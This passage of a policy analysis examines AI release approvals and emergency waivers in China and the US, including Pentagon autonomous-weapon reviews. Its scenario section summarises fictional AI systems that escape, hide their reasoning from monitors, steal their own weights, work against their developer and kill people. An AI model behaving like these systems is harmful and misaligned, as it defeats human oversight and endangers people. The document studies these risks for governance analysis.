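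The 90% requirement allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. A regulator might tolerate that for rude remarks, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a weapon. The CAC's own testers may well be stricter, but outsiders cannot check because the agency does not publish what they test. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content is the top priority. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify everything companies submit.

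### What the assessment barely tests

None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers by itself, deceive its testers or escape human control. An alarming answer might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but the tests are based on a model's replies to questions, and an AI agent can do damage without writing a prohibited sentence. A model with the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra could in principle pass if its answers about politics were acceptable.

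*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard's February 2024 predecessor directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 list of risks omits these dangers. A government-backed framework updated in September 2025 covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding. Chinese developers can test for these dangers voluntarily, but a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of thirteen had published any results.

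Zhang and colleagues want the CAC to accept a filing only if the developer has a safety framework and the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities. This seems easier than creating a new gate, because the CAC can already stop a public launch, though it hardly examines dangerous capabilities. American testers do examine them but have no power to stop a release.

### Filings, waiting times and refusals

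The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20, gives the latest official count. By October 31, 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings, 133 of them in September and October, and 955 of the lighter registrations. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings by the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted nearly 500 in the next ten months. In September and October it accepted more than two a day, which does not suggest a deep investigation of each one, though most of these services are nowhere near the frontier.

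The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may not have planned to launch a service.

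Evidence on waiting times is thin too. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a consultancy's guide, estimates three to six months. Apple waited far longer for approval of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it launched in the United States in October 2024. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) dates news of the approval to July 15, 2026, and Apple's Tim Cook confirmed it in Shanghai that October (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026). The assessment may explain only part of the delay, since Apple also arranged to work with Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba.

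Some companies launch without filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down such services, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content, which suggests that small ones can escape notice for a while. App stores must also check compliance before listing a service. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest.

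### Research, foreign customers and published weights

Article 2 excludes organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it in its own research without the CAC's approval. It can also sell the model only abroad, and some companies may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services that reach Chinese users blocked if they break the rules.

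It is less clear whether the Measures cover published weights, because they regulate services to the public, and putting a file online for others to download isn't obviously a service. Anyone who then runs the model as a public chatbot in China has to file. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, written partly by DeepSeek and Alibaba employees, that describes exemptions for open-source AI as a feature of Chinese regulation. Courts can still hold a developer liable after release. Just Security reports a ruling suggesting that a company that modifies and sells an open model takes on more responsibility than a neutral supplier of technology.

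The filing system reveals little about releases such as Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the weights on July 16, 2026, and the model beat every rival on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. It is unclear whether a filing for K3 preceded the release. If Moonshot also offered K3 through a chatbot in China, that service needed a filing, but the downloadable weights apparently did not.

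The record is clearer for DeepSeek, which became famous for the model it released in January 2025. Pi and colleagues found DeepSeek's first entry in the register in a batch from June 2024. The filing therefore came before the release, but officials can hardly have tested the finished model that early. The entry also seems to belong to the older algorithm register, where filing is largely a formality. DeepSeek's service was on the separate list for generative AI by March 31, 2025 (Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025)).

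Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could have stopped Kimi K3 and other recent open models by legal or other means, and must therefore have found the risk acceptable. That is plausible, but Beijing may not have examined the models. It also has reasons to like open weights, since its officials and armed forces can run the models offline without a foreign supplier cutting them off. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless sees signs of tiered rules for open-weight models.

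### What changed in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. This gives regulators a firmer basis in national law, but the law does not appear to require approval for models.

Other measures mostly extended existing controls to new products. Rules that came into force in July require AI companion services to undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. The CAC also announced in July that seven AI services running on phones had completed their filings. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) also lists new measures on data-security risk assessment in June and a July proposal to bring AI platforms under revised general internet rules.

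The work on AI agents could matter more for catastrophic risk. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), the CAC and two other bodies have issued opinions on agents, and China's standards body is preparing a mandatory security standard for agent applications. That standard would bind companies directly and would be a natural place to require tests for loss of control, though it may focus on data leaks and ordinary security flaws. China still has no general AI law, but in July its main economic planning agency called for faster work on one.

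### Whether an emergency could open the gate

The 24 articles of the Interim Measures contain no emergency exception. China's emergency planning for AI aims to contain dangerous systems rather than release them sooner. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, regulators moved to restrict it in state-owned firms and government agencies.

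Suppose a Chinese developer's outside testers get past a new model's safeguards against hacking on Monday, December 7, 2026, and the developer wants to release the model that Thursday. If it has never filed a chatbot, it would risk breaking the rules by launching one that day without the CAC's acceptance. If it already runs a filed service, it may treat the new model as an update. The standard then calls for a fresh in-house assessment, and the company has ten working days, until December 24, to report any change to its filed information. The CAC might insist on testing the model again, but the rules are unclear about when it must. In either case, the failed hacking test would not count against the model under the 31 risks, and the company could probably publish the weights on Thursday without filing.

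If Beijing wanted a chatbot released sooner, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would not need a waiver. It has published no timetable or pass mark for its tests, so it could finish them in an afternoon or rely on the company's self-assessment. US law required the FDA to publish its reasons when it authorized the Pfizer vaccine early, but the chatbot would just appear in the CAC's next list, probably in January, among a hundred or so other services.

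## Approval steps and written waivers for AI that the US government uses

The United States has formal approval steps and written waivers for AI that the government uses, but they don't determine whether a developer may release a model. A civilian agency must test certain systems before relying on them, unless its chief AI officer waives the test. At the Pentagon, three senior officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before troops can use them, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for an urgent military need.

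### What civilian agencies must do before using high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set the rules for civilian agencies in a memorandum of April 3, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*.

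AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and diagnosing patients. An agency that thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

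A federal agency that wants a frontier model to decide who receives disability benefits must first test it under conditions that reflect the real work. Agencies often can't see the code or training data of a model they buy, so the memorandum lets them test it by sending it questions and checking the answers.

The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give applicants a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system.

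These precautions are reasonable for benefits decisions, and they forbid use by default. However, the agency that wants the system also decides whether the system is ready. The memorandum sets no fines and creates no rights for the public, so an applicant could not sue the agency for skipping the test.

### How an agency waives the safeguards

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular application. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting, then find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and neither requires an emergency.

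The officer cannot delegate waiver decisions and must certify every year that each waiver is still valid. The officer must also report each new waiver to the budget office within 30 days of granting it, with its scope, justification and evidence, but the budget office does not have to approve it.

The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, where law and government policy allow, or state that it has no waivers. This is more disclosure than the EU requires when an authority uses Article 46 to allow a high-risk system. The waiver provisions don't require anyone to publish a government-wide total, so counting the waivers in force means adding up the agencies' separate disclosures.

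Two exemptions could matter more than the waivers. An agency can skip the minimum safeguards for a pilot programme "of limited scale and duration" if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot, though it must still apply them where practicable. The memorandum does not define how small or short a pilot has to be. It also excludes AI used as a component of a national security system and exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards. For weapons, it refers to a separate Pentagon directive.

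### The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

That directive is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), from the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

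A weapon of this kind generally needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it before *fielding*, which means putting the weapon into operational use.

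The officials verify seven things at each stage. For example, before development they check that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that testing has shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These checks relate more closely to the dangers of advanced AI than the ones Chinese regulators apply to chatbots.

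The directive has large exceptions, however. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review, even if software found and ranked the targets. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks such as incoming missiles do not need it either. The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's power grid, although hacking is the frontier-model ability that has most worried officials.

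The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a flexible standard that does not require a person to control the weapon manually. Officials sometimes describe the directive more strictly. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That description is hard to reconcile with a directive that sets out how to approve weapons that choose their own targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

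### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials in the senior review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it. This waiver resembles the one in accounts of an AI catastrophe much more closely than anything in the rules on releasing models does, because a single official can lift an approval requirement on the ground that the country needs a weapon quickly.

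With a waiver, a weapon could reach the battlefield without the three senior officials' approval. The directive's separate section on testing still applies, as does the military services' duty to have lawyers review each weapon.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, but details can go in a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09. The notice goes to a few committees and not to the public, unlike the notice for an emergency medicine.

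Outsiders know very little about how the review has worked and cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the department had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

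The review also depends on the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review a legal requirement. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a register of failures and near misses. The draft makes the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

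### The Pentagon's push for speed

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated many approval steps as obstacles. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two provisions that concern these steps.

The memorandum requires the department to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The criterion favors suppliers that deliver quickly, but it does not require any particular unit to start using a model by the thirtieth day. The 30 days run from public release, a date the developer chooses.

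The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It targets data-sharing restrictions, testing and certification, contracting rules, and *authorizations to operate*, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network, among other barriers. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

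There is a decent case for waiving approval steps. Commercial AI improves so quickly that a year-old model can be far behind, and some approvals repeat work that another office has already done. New models can also be safer than old ones, so a slow approval process can leave soldiers with the less reliable version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better than older models at refusing forbidden cyber requests.

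The board can waive safety tests as easily as paperwork. Directive 3000.09 requires an urgent military need for each waiver of the senior review, but the board has a standing power to grant waivers at an ordinary monthly meeting. Because the memorandum describes its approach as "wartime", the department doesn't need an actual war to justify moving quickly.

It is unclear how much power the board has over the review of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, including the testing rules that the Deputy Secretary's waiver does not cover. The department might then argue that it did not have to notify Congress because it had waived those rules under the January memorandum, not "under" the directive. That argument would be weak, since the notification law covers any waiver under the directive, but the committees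 could not challenge it without knowing about the waiver.

The board cannot waive the 2026 defence act's binding requirements on AI cybersecurity, assessment teams and isolated test environments. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a US Navy officer, compares these requirements with the 30-day standard.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them and the military to give their staff the newest frontier models "without delay". It gives them until October 3 to revise their procurement so they can adopt new models quickly from several suppliers.

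NSPM-11 also requires all AI that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and requires the agencies to test it rigorously. It defines *controllability*, for example, as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the memorandum sets no pass mark and names no official who must refuse a model that falls short. It leaves the testing methods to later documents, some of which may be classified, so outsiders may not be able to read the standard that goes with the published duty to move quickly.

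One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has a good reason for wanting this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But the provision also weakens one of the few checks that remain after release. If a developer discovered that a model was deceiving its users or had a dangerous flaw, it would need the government's agreement to restrict the military's version.

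The memorandum has its own waiver, which allows the government to keep a supplier that refuses its terms but does not relax any safety test. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) singled out this requirement as a key point for suppliers. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and its head must then report the exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

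NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned that a hasty rewrite that weakened the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked Hegseth for answers by June 26. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not the public, so the directive may have been updated without the public knowing.

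### A newly released model on its way into a drone

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples releases its new model on December 10, 2026, three days after outside testers got past its safeguards. The Army wants to use the model in a drone that finds and attacks enemy vehicles by itself. Under its 30-day standard, the Pentagon would want the model deployable by January 9, 2027.

| Step | Who approves | Who can waive it | What record remains |
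|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The developer | Nobody needs to, since no approval exists | The developer's transparency report under California law |
| Contract with the developer | Pentagon contracting officials | For a company whose conduct conflicts with NSPM-11, the Defense Secretary, for up to a year | A written report to two presidential advisers within 30 days |
| Security approval to run on military networks | Pentagon security officials | The Barrier Removal Board, unless a statute requires it | Probably internal only |
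| Testing of the weapon | The Army and the Pentagon's testing offices | Possibly the Barrier Removal Board | Probably internal; a notice to Congress may be due |
| Senior review, before development and again before fielding | Three senior officials each time | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | A notice to the defence committees within 30 days |

The civilian rules in M-25-21 don't apply, because the drone is part of a national security system. To meet the one-month deadline, the Army would have to complete two senior reviews and realistic testing in that time, which is hardly possible for a new weapon. The Army isn't required to meet that deadline for a drone, but a programme manager who wants the newest model has an obvious reason to ask for a waiver.

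If the Deputy Secretary signed a waiver on Monday, January 4, and the drone entered service on January 9, the defence committees would not have to be told until February 3, when the drone could have been in use for 25 days. The testers' finding from December 7 would probably have appeared in the developer's transparency report, but none of the Pentagon's approval steps specifically requires an official to read that report.

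The Army might avoid the senior review if it put the model into a drone that had already passed. The directive requires a new review only if the weapon's algorithms, targets or conditions of use have changed so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Whether a new frontier model counts as a substantial change is a judgment call, which will come up every few months if the department keeps pace with commercial releases. The 30-day standard is unworkable for weapons if every new model triggers a full review, but if none does, the drones in use will soon differ from the ones the officials approved.

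The Army could also use the model to recommend targets to an officer, who then chooses among them. The directive would treat a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous, so it would not need the senior review. The Deputy Secretary would have no review to waive and Congress would receive no notice, although the model might influence far more attacks than a single type of drone could.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

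The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over restrictions that the developer wanted to keep. According to The Next Web, it began when Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The January memorandum had already called for models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and had given the Pentagon 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

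In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

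The appeals ruling matters more to other developers because the argument it accepted is not specific to Anthropic. Every company that updates its model or refuses certain requests has some influence over how the model behaves. If that influence is a security risk, the government could in principle designate any developer that keeps control of its safeguards. The California ruling offers some protection, but only if a court finds that officials were punishing the company for what it said.

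The Pentagon nonetheless had only indirect power over Anthropic's limits. The designation penalised the company for insisting on them but did not remove them from Claude. The Pentagon could instead get a model without those limits from a competitor that accepted "any lawful use". One developer's restriction on military use therefore protects the public only if the other leading developers adopt it too, or if that developer's model is so much better that the military won't do without it.

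In that last case, the government might want to compel a developer to supply its model on the government's terms. The obvious law to use would be the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his short-lived reporting duty. Requiring a company to remove safeguards from its product goes much further than requiring reports, and the company would probably argue that Congress never authorised such an order. The August and September rulings concerned the designations, so they don't settle whether the act would allow it.

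## Catastrophe scenarios in which a crisis suspends the checks

Nobody formally waives an approval that a model needs for release in two widely read 2025 stories of AI catastrophe, or in a crisis exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times with officials and analysts. The checks in these accounts fail because a company decides for itself, a committee votes to carry on, or a crisis makes people want the technology more than they fear it. The White House would also have very little to waive if it wanted an untested American model released today.

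### The committee vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds ever stronger models while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. In the darker of the story's two endings, AI systems that do not share human goals kill nearly everyone in 2030.

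In January 2027, OpenBrain finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to escape and copy itself. It decides not to release the model and instead uses it to speed up its own research. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US officials because it considers the executive branch the only body that could stop the company. It had also promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external deployment only, so British officials don't see Agent-2 and nobody needs to suspend the check.

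OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July, after trailing companies launch strong models of their own. A week beforehand, it gives the model to outside evaluators. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can guide amateurs through designing one. OpenBrain goes ahead anyway. Its best argument is that the model resists attempts to trick it while it stays on the company's servers, though the government thinks terrorists who stole the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. No official has to approve the release, and ordinary commercial competition speeds it up.

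In the scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October warning that Agent-4, the model now doing most of OpenBrain's research, seems to be working against the company. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The committee's authority comes from an amendment to a defence contract, not from a statute. Safety researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the rival company DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending, in which everyone eventually dies, and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

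The committee has no standard to waive, so it is only using its power to decide. This arrangement comes closer to a binding gate than most real rules do, because government employees share the decision and it covers internal use. But Agent-4 keeps running unless the committee stops it, and some voting members come from the company that depends on Agent-4.

The only explicit waiver in the darker ending comes in 2028, when the United States and China create special economic zones where AI plans the building of factories and laboratories and "red tape is waived". Kokotajlo and colleagues do not specify which rules are waived or who approves the waiver. They write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, so the waiver speeds up a decline that humans probably could no longer stop. The more hopeful ending has similar zones, which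 suggests that waiving red tape does not decide the outcome.

In the story, American generals also put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and rush the newest model into the armed forces. In the real Pentagon, some of the resulting weapons would probably need the senior review for autonomous weapons or the Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent military need. A formal waiver would fit most naturally at this point in the story, but the deployment gets only one sentence.

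### How Sable gets out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic tests a new model, Sable, by running it on 200,000 specialised chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. During the night its reasoning changes into a form Galvanic's monitors can't interpret. The engineers like the results and train the model further on them, which reinforces the plans hidden in that reasoning. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and copies of it begin to coordinate and steal the model's weights.

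Galvanic makes the decision alone, and it isn't especially reckless. On the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that a careless company would have made readers think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about the industry. It adds that the most reckless developer matters most, because it can build what the careful ones refuse to. A companion answer, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, predicts that real companies will blunder more.

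The story weakens the case for a government veto. A regulator using Galvanic's tests would also have found a model that was good at mathematics and gave no sign of trouble, and would probably have approved it. A veto would have helped only if the regulator had better tests or refused any model whose reasoning it could not read.

A crisis does break down resistance later in the book. Sable engineers a virus that gives its victims cancer, and the world turns every available chip over to a smaller model, Sable-mini, to design a cure for each patient. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and the resulting shortage of workers ends all opposition to automation. No official has to suspend a rule on AI for this to happen. Under real American law, the FDA would have to let patients take the cures, perhaps through an emergency exception, but Sable-mini would need no permission to design them.

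### What officials ask for in a simulated crisis

RAND's exercises show how people react to a simulated crisis, rather than how an author imagines they would. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers. They learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world. Fifty people took part across four runs, including seven current or former senior officials.

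Players in every run of the exercise first wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, and complained that the government had neither the plans nor the technical means to do so. But at least some players in every run also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan for developing and deploying such defences rapidly. A White House might ask a developer with a stronger model for the same thing, though nobody in the exercise waived a release rule to get such a model.

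Players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but they wanted China's help if a rogue AI was behind the attack. They saw these responses as incompatible.

In a second RAND exercise, also called *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) told players that China would spend $200 billion on achieving artificial general intelligence within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have achieved it and wanted government support. Players often favoured relaxing energy regulations. Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. Those more worried about safety leaned towards an understanding with China.

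*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which German, Dutch and French officials had to respond to criminals using a state-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model and had to depend on what its developer told them. An official in that position could have the formal power to refuse a release and still end up deferring to the developer's opinion.

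These games were short, and the players advised an imaginary president without having to live with the result, so the games are better evidence of what officials would try first than of what a government would finally do. The players turned to shutdowns, faster procedures and information from companies rather than the emergency clause of an approval law.

### One evening in December 2026

Suppose a cyberattack is spreading through American hospitals and electricity companies on December 15, 2026. A large Californian developer finished training a new model the week before. Early results suggest it finds and repairs software flaws better than anything on the market, but the company has barely begun its safety tests and no outsider has tried to break its safeguards. At 6 p.m. a White House official phones the chief executive and asks the company to release the model to the public by midnight.

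| Rule | Does it forbid the release tonight? | Who could lift it | What record would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on releasing models | No such prohibition exists | Nobody needs to | None |
| Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | No | The developer can decline it, and officials can finish it in an hour | None that the order requires |
| The developer's safety framework | Yes, if it makes release wait for the tests | The developer's own leaders | Perhaps a new version on its website |
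| California's SB 53 | Only if the release would break the published framework or go out without a transparency report | No official, though the developer can change the framework and a conflicting federal contract can displace the law | The report, due by midnight, and any material change to the framework, due by January 14, 2027 |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | No, because both start on January 1, 2027 | Nobody needs to | None |
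| Export controls | Not unless the Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter like Anthropic's | The Commerce Secretary | A private letter |
| The EU AI Act | Possibly, in Europe, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice | Nobody in Washington, but the developer can leave Europe out | A report to the EU's AI Office if the model launches there |
| Safeguards for civilian agencies | Not the release, but perhaps an agency's use of the model | The agency's chief AI officer | A report to the White House budget office within 30 days and usually a public summary |

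The only rule likely to stop the company is its own, and how firmly it does so depends on the wording. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a model this good at hacking would need adequate safeguards before release. One clause lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model, but not because of a cyberattack. To release the model, the company's leaders would have to decide that the untested safeguards were good enough or rewrite the rule. If the developer were Anthropic, the official would be asking Dario Amodei to abandon a pause on general releases that he had announced 15 days earlier and could end that evening.

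SB 53 would hardly slow a well-advised company. Like the developer in the earlier Monday example, its leaders could post a framework without the testing condition by 10 p.m., along with a transparency report admitting that most of the tests were unfinished. If they skipped these steps, the governor could not excuse the company in advance, but the Attorney General could decline to sue and might never explain why.

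The federal government has one tool somewhat like a waiver, SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts. The Pentagon could sign a contract that evening requiring delivery by midnight and forbidding the company to publish anything about the model. The company could then argue that its state duties no longer applied, and the public might not see the contract for years.

The chief executive might refuse. *AI 2027* has the president use the Defense Production Act against rival AI companies, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the act could allow this, by letting the government compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The act would be most useful for getting the model to the government's own defenders. Forcing a company to offer an untested product to everybody is a much bigger step, and the company could fight it in court.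 It might not want to after the Commerce Department made Anthropic's best models unavailable within hours in June.

On this timetable, the company releases the model at midnight, and the public record consists of two documents on its website. The FDA had to justify its early authorization of the Pfizer vaccine in public, but here nobody outside the company has to make any findings.

The form of the release matters more than any row of the table. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off as soon as testers find something terrible, but it cannot recall weights it has published so that hospitals can run the model offline, and attackers will have those weights too. A sensible official would ask the company to give access only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. That would limit the harm, but it would still release an untested model.

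### If there is nothing to suspend

On one reading, the evening in December shows that the familiar scenario, in which the president signs away an approval requirement, assumes a stronger safety system than the country has. This mistake can also make readers complacent, because they may take comfort from every week in which nobody signs such a requirement away.

The claim is right about American rules on release, but not about every check on AI. Companies do hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and one that shipped an untested model would risk lawsuits and perhaps a European fine. Some approvals are also binding. A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, and the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has a written waiver for urgent military need, so a story about an emergency waiver for such a weapon is accurate. The criticism also doesn't apply to *AI 2027* or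 the Sable story, since neither includes an invented approval for the release of a model.

If this reading is right, the decisive scene in these scenarios belongs in a product meeting, probably on an ordinary day, rather than in the Oval Office. An emergency declaration is a less useful warning sign than how long outside testers had with a model and which tests its transparency report lists as unfinished.

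### If the break is informal

One reply is that people lose something real when a company drops a promise or officials skip a review, whatever the law calls it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini a week after outsiders first see it, and keeps the British uninformed about an earlier model by defining its sharing agreement to cover only externally deployed systems. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because rivals might not pause too. Some players in RAND's race exercise wanted to bypass normal procedure for similar reasons.

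Companies edit policies constantly, often for good reasons, so a theory that counts every edit as a broken check can never be shown to be wrong. An edit is a stronger example of a broken check if the old practice would have held back a particular model and the change came after the pressure to release it. The midnight release meets both conditions. Anthropic's February rewrite fits less well, because competition was the stated reason but no particular model was known to be waiting on the change.

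Flexibility also has a serious defence. If the new model really could get hospitals running again, a rule that held it back for a month would lead to deaths, and the company might be right to set its own rule aside. But it should have to explain itself afterwards. Informal checks usually don't ensure this, because a company can drop a review that no law required without owing the public a reason.

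This reading gives a writer better material than a signing ceremony would, such as an argument over what "deployment" means or a safety team learning of a decision after the executives have made it. It also makes observers' work harder, because they need dated copies of each company's framework and must know which reviews usually happen to notice a missing one. Insiders will often know first, as in *AI 2027*, where the public learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo, so whistleblower protections like those in SB 53 are more useful here than a rule about publishing waivers.

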